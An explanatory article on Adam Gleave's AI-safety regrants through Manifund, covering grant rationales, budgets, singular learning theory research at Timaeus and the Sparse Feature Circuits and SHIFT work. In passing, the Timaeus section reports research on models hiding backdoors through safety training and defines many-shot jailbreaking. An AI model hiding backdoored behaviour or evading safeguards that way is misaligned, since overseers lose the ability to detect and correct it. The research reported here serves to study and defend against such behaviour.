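# Adam Gleave's AI safety regrants through Manifund

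## Manifund's regranting programme and Gleave's budget, 2023 to 2026

Adam Gleave is a computer scientist who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2023 he also became a regrantor, someone who gives away other people's money at their own discretion. The money came through Manifund, a US non-profit funding platform that publishes each grant with the grantmaker's name, the amount and the reasons. Gleave's public record lists eight grants between 2023 and early 2025, totalling $237,632. They funded research on how neural networks learn and compute, individuals who were travelling or changing careers, and one policy organisation. He had two budgets, of $400,000 and $225,000, and used less than a tenth of the first.

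### How a regrant works

Manifund opened its regranting programme in the summer of 2023 with about $2 million to distribute over six months. The model came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had moved about $100 million in six months before the exchange collapsed. Manifund's launch post set out a procedure that has changed little since:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among regrantors.
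2. A regrantor finds a project, usually through a conversation with the person who wants to do it. People in search of money can also post proposals on the site for any regrantor to pick up.
3. The regrantor recommends a sum and publishes a written rationale.
4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, legitimate and in line with the charity's mission.
5. Manifund credits the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money.

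The fourth step is a light check. Manifund can veto a grant "for any reason" but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. Its rules exclude political campaigns and allow regrantors to fund their own projects under closer scrutiny. The fifth step involves most of the paperwork. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* (2026) lists grant agreements, bank transfers and fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a registered charity receives a donation on behalf of a person or project without charitable status. Fiscal sponsorship matters for Gleave's grants because many of his recipients were individuals.

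Gleave's written rationales make his decisions open to study. Manifund's form has four headings: the main points in favour, the donor's main reservations, the process for deciding the amount, and conflicts of interest. The last includes a prompt for regrantors to disclose romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family ties. Gleave filled in all four headings for his first three grants. He wrote a paragraph or two of free comment for the next four, and added a separate note on his ties to the recipient for the largest of those four.

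### The case against committees

Gleave had already worked with the main alternative to regranting. From February 2020 to January 2022 he was a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, where a committee scores each proposal and the fund pays for those whose average score clears a bar. In 2022 he finished a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and his research background let him judge technical proposals. By the time Manifund gave him a budget, he was running FAR.AI full-time.

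Manifund argues for giving money to an individual regrantor partly because it is faster. A regrantor needs nobody else's vote, and by 2025 Manifund could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of a recommendation. Manifund also argues that regrantors hear of projects through their own work before any application exists, can promise money on the spot, and can back a speculative idea that a group might vote down. *Regranting in 2026*, a Manifund fundraising post, claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because anyone with specialised contacts will notice a few good opportunities that a foundation misses.

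Some readers of the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum had doubts. A commenter named Ozzie, who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, thought he made better grants in a team and liked having votes averaged. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's two staff members at the time, replied that teams take effort to coordinate and that he would lean towards speed for grants below about $20,000. Other commenters pointed out that regrantors mostly fund people they already know, so a cohort drawn from one place will fund a single social circle. Chen and his colleague Rachel Weinberg conceded that the first cohort leaned heavily towards the San Francisco Bay Area. This objection is harder to answer than the one about teamwork, because the programme's main selling point is that regrantors know the people they fund. Gleave had supervised or advised several of the people he went on to fund.

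### Who paid

In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, whom it calls "D". D liked the Future Fund's system and wanted to put about $1.5 million into regrantors that year. According to Chen, D nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, including Gleave. Manifund chose a second group, with about $50,000 each, and funded them mainly with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on catastrophic risks. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) also gives the $1.5 million figure for D.

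The source of the 2024 money is less clear. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application from early 2024, announced a second round of $1.5 million for April, mainly for regrantors with expertise in AI safety, but did not name a donor. In a September 2023 review, D had judged the grants somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing for another year. D is therefore the most likely donor for 2024, though this is a guess.

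### The ledger

Manifund's ledger for Gleave shows how long ago each transaction was made instead of its date, so the dates below are approximate. They are based on the conferences that two grants paid for and on the April 2024 start of the second round. The last row comes from a later Manifund review, and its balance is calculated as if there were no other transactions in the meantime.

| Date | Entry | Amount | Balance |
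|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Deposit from Manifund | +$400,000 | $400,000 |
| Summer 2023 | Introductory resources for singular learning theory | −$10,530 | $389,470 |
| Turn of 2023–24 | Automatic discovery of circuits in language models | −$25,000 | $364,470 |
| Spring 2024 | Return of unspent money to Manifund | −$364,470 | $0 |
| Spring 2024 | Deposit from Manifund | +$225,000 | $225,000 |
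| Spring 2024 | Travel to a machine learning conference (ICLR) | −$1,500 | $223,500 |
| Early summer 2024 | Travel to a conference on fairness and accountability (FAccT) | −$1,650 | $221,850 |
| Late summer 2024 | Next steps in developmental interpretability | −$50,000 | $171,850 |
| Late summer 2024 | Relocation to Montreal for AI safety work | −$10,000 | $161,850 |
| Late summer 2024 | AI safety communications strategy and career transition | −$38,952 | $122,898 |
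| February 2025 | General support for SaferAI | −$100,000 | $22,898 |

Gleave gave $35,530 from his first budget, or about 9% of it. By the autumn of 2024 he had given $102,102 from the second, or about 45%, for a total of $137,632 across seven grants. His eighth grant, to SaferAI, brought the share of the second budget he had given to about 90%.

The 9% figure needs some care because Manifund's review of 2023 seems at first to contradict the ledger. According to the review, much of the large regrantors' money looked likely to go unspent until the last weeks of the year, when "Dan, Evan, and Adam" made late recommendations and used up their remaining budgets (Dan Hendrycks and Evan Hubinger were two other large regrantors). The ledger, however, shows Gleave making one grant of $25,000 around that time and then returning $364,470.

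The most likely explanation is that the $400,000 was a spending limit rather than money set aside for Gleave. Manifund describes five regrantors with maximum budgets of about $400,000 each, all drawing on a single pool of $1.4 million, so the limits added up to about $600,000 more than the pool. Others drew heavily on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 to a single set of research projects, and Manifund raised Hubinger's budget because he was so active. The pool could run out while Gleave's page still showed a large balance. Manifund reported that all of the money went to projects and that it had to reject two late recommendations it would otherwise have approved. It did not name the regrantors who made them, and one may have been Gleave. If the $400,000 was only a limit, the 9% is the share of his allowance that Gleave used, but most of the "returned" $364,470 may never have been unspent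 cash.

### Why the money moved slowly

In the same comment on the launch post, Ozzie wrote that one "obvious failure mode" was that regrantors might not spend much of their money, since good applicants are hard to attract and the work is not easy. Chen replied that this was one of his top concerns. Manifund had issued budgets a few weeks earlier, and grants were already coming in more slowly than it had expected. He hoped the public launch would bring in more applications.

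A week later the programme had committed about $70,000 across six large grants. In its "week 1" post, Manifund guessed at three causes of the bottleneck: regrantors were busy, write-ups took time, and there was "funder chicken", in which each regrantor holds back to see whether someone else will pay first. The remedy was an online "grantathon", an evening for regrantors to write up and review grants together. The pace picked up, and Manifund later reported commitments of $670,000, about a third of an initial $1.9 million.

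By the end of the year, Manifund had a more specific explanation for why the large regrantors made few grants. It thought D had picked people whose strong credentials and good judgement put them in high demand, and that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Consistent with this, the five large regrantors together supported 15 grants from their $1.4 million, while the eleven small ones together supported 41 from $400,000. Hubinger was the exception among the large regrantors, with nine grants. Manifund also suspected that its own deadline had contributed, because it gave regrantors a reason to wait until the last week before their budgets expired.

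These explanations are for the programme as a whole. Gleave published reasons for the grants he made but not for leaving money unspent. Being busy is a plausible reason for the head of a growing research organisation. The other two guesses fit him poorly, at least at the beginning, because the "week 1" post featured his first grant as grant of the week, with a long rationale, and he had paid the whole sum requested without waiting for anyone.

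### The SaferAI grant

Gleave's largest grant, $100,000 to SaferAI, took 44% of the second budget and was the one Manifund publicly expressed doubts about. SaferAI works on methods and standards for managing the risks of AI systems, and it publishes ratings of how well the leading AI companies manage theirs. It used Manifund to seek the next $300,000 of its budget, which it planned to spend on hiring machine learning researchers to develop risk models, expanding the role of part-time senior staff, recruiting a pool of research assistants, and starting to pay its executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants. Gleave's grant covered a third of the $300,000.

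In 2025 Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, listed the SaferAI grant in *What makes a good "regrant"?* as one of three that had perhaps been a poor fit for regranting. Richardson thought SaferAI was doing good work but that its leaders were inexperienced for the speed at which it was growing, a concern Gleave had also raised. SaferAI already had several institutional funders. Richardson expressed low confidence in this judgement, and was happier about the part of the plan that would pay Campos a salary.

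Gleave defended the grant, telling Manifund that SaferAI was one of very few policy organisations to have gained any traction in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. It also could not take money from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, which left it with few other sources of funding. This is a good answer to the concern about existing funders, and it fits one of Manifund's own criteria for a good regrant, that a bigger funder might miss it, but it does not resolve the concern about management.

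Chen added that each of the three doubtful cases was a grant of $100,000 or more to an established organisation with plenty of money, made by a single regrantor who is "extraordinarily busy". He compared such grants to putting more money into a company that investors have already discovered, whereas he thought regranting should resemble an early bet on an unknown one. He qualified this by writing that busy people are often busy because they are competent, and that a single large bet is sometimes right. Of Gleave's eight grants, the pattern fits only the one to SaferAI, which was twice the size of his next largest and made up 42% of everything he gave. Most of the others were small and went to individuals.

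### Since 2025

Gleave was not among the first ten regrantors whom Manifund announced for its 2025 round. By then Manifund was looking for regrantors with time to spare, ideally five hours a month or more. *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's index of the programme's grants, lists 146 between April 2025 and June 2026, none of them Gleave's. They total $2.0 million out of a budget of $2.1 million. In his entry in Manifund's directory, Gleave now says "I am no longer active on this platform" and asks people not to e-mail him about applications.

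Manifund would like Gleave to return as a regrantor. In a 2026 post, it names him among former regrantors whose grants "looked good" and describes his grants as career transition funding and travel expenses for promising young researchers. Those categories account for roughly a fifth of the money he gave and exclude both SaferAI and the technical research. The post is a wish list, and not everyone on it has agreed to take part. If Manifund raises $2 million, it would like to offer each person on the list $50,000, an eighth of Gleave's maximum budget in 2023.

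## Two grants for research on singular learning theory, 2023 and 2024

Gleave's first regrant and his second-largest both funded work on singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than twenty years. They totaled $60,530, about a quarter of the money he regranted. Both times, he wrote that he did not understand the theory well enough to judge it.

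### What the theory is about

Classical statistics often assumes that every setting of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, makes the model behave differently. Neural networks break this assumption because many settings produce exactly the same behaviour. Statisticians call such models singular, and SLT is a theory of how they learn.

Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by two parameters, a and b. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give y = 6x. If the data follow y = 6x, no amount of data will distinguish between them, and the best settings form a curve of all the pairs whose product is 6. Because only the product affects the predictions, the model behaves as if it had one parameter.

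The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this. Around a trained model's parameters is a region containing all the nearby parameter settings whose loss, or prediction error, is within a small tolerance of the trained model's. The LLC is the number of times the region's volume halves when the tolerance is halved, in the limit of very small tolerances. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes it as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter setting that is half as far from the truth.

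For an ordinary model with two parameters, the region is an ellipse whose area halves once, so the LLC is 1. In the a-times-b model, the region is a thin strip along the curve. Its length stays the same while its width shrinks by a factor of √2. Two such reductions would halve the area, so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for an ordinary model with one parameter.

The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters a model effectively uses. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that it does not measure how steeply the loss rises around the trained model. Multiplying the loss by ten makes it rise more steeply but leaves the LLC unchanged. Researchers cannot measure the volume directly in a large network, so they let the parameters wander at random near their trained values and record how much the loss rises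 on average. A larger rise means a higher LLC.

Watanabe used this quantity to work out how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. Such a learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates on data. After n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest nL + λ log n, ignoring smaller terms, where L is the loss and λ is the LLC. Because the first term grows faster, the learner can favour a simple but less accurate solution when it has few examples, then switch to a complex, accurate one as it sees more. If the complex solution's LLC is higher by 10 and its loss is lower by 0.01, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples.

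Developmental interpretability applies this idea to neural networks by tracking the LLC during training to find out when new structure forms. Watanabe proved the core theorems for Bayesian learners, but neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, and the link between the two kinds of learning is still a hypothesis. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an online introduction, calls it speculative to apply the theory to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

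### The 2023 grant for a literature review

In July 2023 Gleave gave $10,530 to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a researcher in Australia who had six weeks free between two paid research jobs. The stated goal was to review the literature on singular learning theory. Gleave wrote that interest in the theory had exploded among alignment researchers, that a good introduction could save many of them time, and that a scholarly review would also make the subject accessible to machine learning researchers in general. Farrugia-Roberts had already studied the field and collected a database of papers for his master's thesis.

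Gleave mainly doubted whether SLT would improve our understanding of neural networks. He accepted that there was a gap to fill, since traditional learning theory makes predictions about deep networks that experiments contradict. But he wrote that "grandiose theories pop up now and again" and rarely work out. His example was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a much simpler, linear model and had been fashionable a year earlier. He was also wary because SLT had existed for decades before machine learning researchers took it up. Enough people were excited about SLT for him to risk a small sum, but he described the grant as "definitely not me endorsing singular learning theory".

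Even if the theory worked, it might help people build more powerful AI as much as safer AI. Gleave argued that better understanding should help safety more, because trial and error is usually enough to make a system that works most of the time, but a system with strong guarantees needs theory. He still saw a "non-trivial backfire risk", because better understanding would speed up both safety and capabilities.

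He was more precise about the salary. The grant came to $91,260 a year (he first wrote $92,260 and then corrected it), and he compared this with several other figures:

- US PhD stipends were about $50,000.
- FAR.AI paid its research engineers $80,000 to $175,000.
- Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, paid machine learning researchers at least $140,000.
- The median for tech workers in Australia was $54,000, although short-term contractors often earned up to twice as much as employees.

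The last comparison is the closest match, and it puts the grant near the top of the range for a contractor. Gleave added that independent researchers should generally earn less than staff at alignment organisations, because he expected people to get more done where they have mentors. He also disclosed that he had supervised Farrugia-Roberts as an intern in 2021 and was still doing a little work with him to publish the results.

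Farrugia-Roberts never finished the review. In *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, he reported in 2024 that he had recruited some co-authors and produced a sketch, and wrote, "I consider this project to have failed." He also explained that he had pitched the six weeks more broadly, as a way to contribute to alignment research between jobs, and that Gleave had been most excited about the review and had emphasised it in the write-up. During the same weeks he learned to use Google's specialised AI chips, taught other alignment researchers to use them, and replicated an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its input without further training.

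The replication grew into "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning", the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, since retitled. They trained two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The other, with about 3 million, learned to predict text. The researchers tracked the LLC throughout training and marked a new stage wherever its curve levelled off, then checked whether anything had changed inside the model.

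The researchers found changes in the model in most stages. In its first 900 training steps, the language model learned to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the one before it. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. By step 17,000 it had formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. In some stages the LLC fell, which suggests that the model was becoming simpler. They had no full theoretical explanation for this. They presented the work as two case studies and did not claim to have shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

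Farrugia-Roberts helped with the code and tuning for the regression model and led the writing of the paper's current main text. According to the acknowledgements, "private individuals" sponsored part of his work, which probably refers to the Manifund grant. His contribution to this paper is a good result for six weeks' pay, although Gleave funded him to do something else. An introduction was still needed after the grant ended. In 2026 Farrugia-Roberts wrote that he was "steering introductory SLT material development" with Iliad, an organisation that supports mathematical research on alignment.

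### The 2024 grant to Timaeus

Several of the paper's authors belonged to Timaeus, a non-profit that Jesse Hoogland and others launched in October 2023 to work on developmental interpretability. In the summer of 2024, Timaeus used the paper as evidence that its approach worked and asked for money to apply the approach to practical safety problems. Its proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, was for $670,000 to fund four projects over eight months. Donors gave $80,680, including $50,000 from Gleave. The total was 12% of the request and less than the $100,000 that Timaeus wanted just to finish projects that already had some funding.

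Gleave justified the grant by pointing to the people at Timaeus. He was impressed by how quickly it had built a strong team and how much research and outreach it had produced. He also gave it some credit for popularising the study of how networks change during training. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, had since taken up that study.

He was much less sure of the research. He had not had time to evaluate it in depth and did not want people to defer to him on it. A year after his first SLT grant, he still did not understand the theory well enough to say whether the approach was workable, and he again cited the neural tangent kernel as a reason to demand more evidence. He expected Timaeus to notice and move on if SLT proved a dead end. This is a coherent reason to fund a team whose theory a funder cannot assess, but it depends heavily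 on knowing the team.

Gleave knew Timaeus well and disclosed two conflicts of interest. He was an informal adviser who met team members about once a month, though he was not on the board and nobody at Timaeus reported to him. Hoogland also worked from FAR.Labs, FAR.AI's co-working space in Berkeley, so FAR.AI might earn a little more if Timaeus hired locally.

Austin Chen approved the grant and thanked Gleave for the disclosure. He wrote that Manifund does not generally require regrantors to be free of conflicts of interest, as long as they disclose them. He added that Manifund would very likely support a grant from Gleave to FAR.AI itself for a project Gleave thought important. Manifund's written policy is somewhat stricter. It applies closer scrutiny to regrantors' own projects, including those they only advise, and regrantors generally may not pay their own salaries. Chen did not say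 in his comment what the extra scrutiny involved in this case.

Manifund later used Gleave's comment to promote its programme. In March 2025 its regranting page quoted the whole paragraph of praise under his name but left out the next paragraph, which contains all his reservations. The quotation is accurate, and most of it is about how well Timaeus was run. But it also praises the group's "distinctive research vision", and a donor reading only that page would not learn that Gleave had declined to vouch for the research.

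### What became of the four projects

Hoogland published a final report in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. Timaeus had not tried to complete all four projects, partly because it had raised so little of the money and partly because its priorities had changed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and other funders had covered the rest of its costs.

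**Evaluations based on understanding.** Timaeus wanted to test how a model works as well as how it behaves. It took up this project first and, with AISI, tried to use the LLC to tell whether a model had memorised a benchmark or learned something more general. Timaeus did not publish the results, because other researchers had independently developed some of the main ideas.

Some of what remained went into a paper that AISI funded. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They rounded each parameter to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than a fixed amount. Across much of the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, the size of this set rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters,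 so Timaeus achieved its aim of using the LLC on models with billions of parameters.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks because its points come from successive stages of the same training runs. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. The researchers also warned that LLC estimates depend on the settings of the estimation procedure and probably differ from the true values.

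**Detecting backdoors.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Timaeus expected a version of the LLC restricted to certain data to reveal when a model processes slightly different inputs in an unexpected way, but Timaeus did not build a detector. According to Hoogland, someone else independently succeeded with a similar project, using a closely related measure called the Bayesian influence function. That result is encouraging for the idea but is little evidence that the grant was useful.

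**Simplicity and deception.** Earlier research had found that safety training could teach a model to hide a backdoor instead of removing it, perhaps because hiding it is simpler. Timaeus proposed to study this with SLT, and the conceptual part became a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025), with Farrugia-Roberts as one of three joint first authors. *You Are What You Eat* applies Watanabe's formula to alignment and argues that even if the training data make well-aligned behaviour the most accurate solution, training may favour a simpler, less aligned one for some time, and could perhaps stay there. Human values are full of exceptions and edge cases, so there should be many of these simpler solutions.

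Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also reply to the objection that alignment needs no theory because trial and error has worked so far. They write that early engineers built steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures. Gleave had made much the same argument in 2023. This argument is a reason to want some theory of deep learning, but it does not resolve his main doubt, which was whether SLT is the right one.

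The applied part led to *Patterning*, in which Wang and Murfet choose training data to produce a desired internal structure. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the induction circuit formed sooner when they gave certain tokens more weight, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less.

They also trained small models to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: the brackets nest properly, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies only the second. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, and used the estimates to find examples that would make one rule harder to learn. Retraining on an adjusted mix of examples changed the share of models that learned each rule. This is the most direct evidence from the four projects that the theory can be used to control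 what a model learns, though only in very small models. Hoogland says the continuing work is aimed at biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

**Many-shot jailbreaking** is a way to get past a model's safeguards by filling its input with many examples of bad behaviour. Timaeus did not do the project. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of how to find inputs that draw out a given behaviour. They worked with toy transformers and had mixed results compared with the standard method.

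None of the four projects produced what Timaeus had proposed, although two contributed to published research. Gleave's $50,000 can probably be credited with little of that research, because it paid for a small part of an organisation with several larger funders. His confidence in the team looks better justified, because Timaeus kept producing research as it dropped or reshaped projects in response to changing circumstances, and by 2026 it had attracted far more money.

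### The merger and the 53-fold claim

In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new non-profit that aims to find principled reasons to be confident that very advanced AI will behave as intended. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus and three from AISI. Resolution plans to pursue SLT as one of several approaches. The founders write that SLT might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

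A month later Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

Manifund saw this as a triumph for its own early support. Its regrantors had given Timaeus about $143,000 in 2023, and Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what that would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up:

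1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all sources in 2023.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 53-fold return.
4. At that rate, the $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting to date.

Manifund also assumes that all donations in a year count as one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year. It calls the 20% conservative, which is true if only the founding team is considered. But the result changes a lot with the inputs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. If only the base grant is counted, the return is 36-fold and the stake is worth about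 $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget it was supposed to repay.

The calculation also seems to leave out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three years after 2023, the 53-fold return would drop to about 27-fold, and the stake would be worth $3.9 million.

A larger problem is that the comparison measures money raised rather than good done. One funder's decision to spend $160 million shows confidence in Resolution's plans, which the organisation had barely begun to carry out. The figure also doesn't account for what would have happened without Manifund. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. Hoogland does say that the 2023 money let the team start months earlier and that public backing helped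 it win other grants. Those benefits are real, but much more modest than a 53-fold return.

The 2023 money came from Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Gleave's ledger shows no payment to Timaeus that year, so the claim is not about him. Timaeus had already raised $800,000 by the time he gave his $50,000.

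## The 2023 grant for finding circuits in language models

Around the end of 2023, Gleave gave $25,000 to Can Rager, a junior researcher who wanted to combine two recent ideas for looking inside a neural network. It was the last grant from Gleave's first budget, most of which he never used.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that carries out one identifiable task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers had written programs that find circuits automatically, and Rager had co-written a paper on one such method. These programs described circuits in terms of neurons, the network's individual units. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to understand. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features, many of which have a recognisable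 meaning. Rager's Manifund proposal was to test whether circuits are easier to find and understand when built from features instead of neurons.

He would work with Sam Marks, a postdoctoral interpretability researcher, and David Bau, the professor who ran Marks's lab. They already had preliminary circuits for subject-verb agreement. Next, they aimed to distinguish one concept inside a model from another, highly correlated concept by looking at how the model computes each. This is a simple version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of finding out what a model represents as true when its answers may only reflect what people believe.

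### Gleave's reasons and the size of the stipend

Gleave called the project an "obvious next step" that nobody else seemed to be taking. He also thought that Rager had relevant experience and that Bau's lab was well known and competent. He had reservations about Rager's short track record and the high risk of the research. The proposal listed similar risks: feature circuits might prove hard to find or understand, Bau might be short of time, and Marks, whose doctorate was in mathematics, might have little engineering experience.

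Gleave based the amount on past grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which suggested a going rate of $6,000 to $9,000 a month for junior independent researchers. He went towards the top of that range because Rager might have to pay for an office and planned to spend some of the time in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is expensive. He did not say how many months the grant would cover, but $25,000 would last a little under three months at $9,000 a month, or a little over four at $6,000.

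The office also created a small conflict of interest because Rager might rent a desk at FAR.AI's FAR.Labs. Gleave disclosed this, as Manifund requires. He wrote that renting there was not a condition of the grant, that he had encouraged Rager to look elsewhere too, and that one more member would make no material difference to FAR.AI's finances.

### How the method works

The team released a first version of its paper in March 2024, a few months after the grant. The final version is Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

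At each layer, a language model represents the text as an activation, a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation x into a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and the error ε is the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses. In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They kept the error term so that the sum equals the original activation exactly and the model behaves as before, which let them treat both features and errors as working parts of the model.

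The next step is to measure how much each part matters. Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let the score m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of a feature a is the change in the score when the model reads "The teacher" but a has the value it would have had on "The teachers":

effect of a = m("The teacher", with a from "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

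Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, so the researchers estimate it from the slope of the score:

effect of a ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (change in a)

If a feature for plural nouns goes from 0 to 4 and the score rises by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect is 2. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features. This estimate is too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the slopes at ten evenly spaced points between the two values.

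They averaged the effects over many examples and kept as the circuit's nodes every feature or error whose average effect, positive or negative, was larger in size than a threshold. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, they multiplied the slope of the score with respect to d, the slope of d with respect to u, and the change in u. Where u also influences d through a node in between, they subtracted that indirect effect to avoid counting it twice. They used a second threshold to choose which edges to keep.

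### Circuits for grammar

The main test used four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ran it on the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia and on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has over 2 billion parameters. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting every part of the model outside the circuit to its average value and checking how much of the model's performance remained. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every part set to its average.

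About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. When the nodes were neurons instead of features, explaining half took about 1,500 for Pythia and about 50,000 for Gemma. Paid raters also found the Pythia features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

These numbers make features look somewhat better than they are. The feature circuits include error nodes, each of which can carry far more information than one neuron, and removing the errors from the model's main information channel severely disrupted the model. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early layers mostly handle specific words and the test sentences used different ones.

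The circuits that the researchers studied in detail were also much less complete. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", they chose circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits follow a sensible procedure. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the teacher ends, and the singular or plural information moves to that point to select the verb. But each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this explanation covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

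### SHIFT

The researchers then used feature circuits to repair a biased classifier with a method they called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained classifiers on top of both models to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could tell them apart by gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

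SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's answers on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's last layer on the same biased data.

The researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma, mostly because those features tracked gender. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test data, where chance accuracy for gender is 50%. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

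| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
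| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it never used a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. On Gemma, removing features without retraining did some damage. An existing method that classifies a text by how close it is to a list of concepts did better than SHIFT before retraining, but not after.

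### How far SHIFT met the proposal's aim

Rager had proposed to separate a concept from a highly correlated one. The correlation in SHIFT's training data was perfect, so the team did more than he had promised in that respect. But he had wanted to tell the concepts apart by how the model computes them, whereas in SHIFT a person judges each feature mainly by the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely.

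This difference matters for the harder problem behind the proposal. In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, Marks (2024) called SHIFT the strongest proof of concept yet for using interpretability to reduce existential risk, but expected the judging step "to completely fail" on ELK. A model might have one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans", and humans couldn't tell them apart using examples they can check. Marks hoped that the features' roles in circuits would help, which is close to Rager's original plan. The team had also generated circuits for thousands of automatically discovered behaviours, which might have served as raw material, but Marks called that work "pretty slapdash" and had no good way to judge its quality.

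One reader objected that SHIFT had relied on more than the biased data, because the team had interpreted the features using a large general text collection that probably contains male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the biased biographies would have worked about as well, because a feature that responds to female pronouns is easy to recognise. He accepted that this might not be true of larger models and subtler behaviours.

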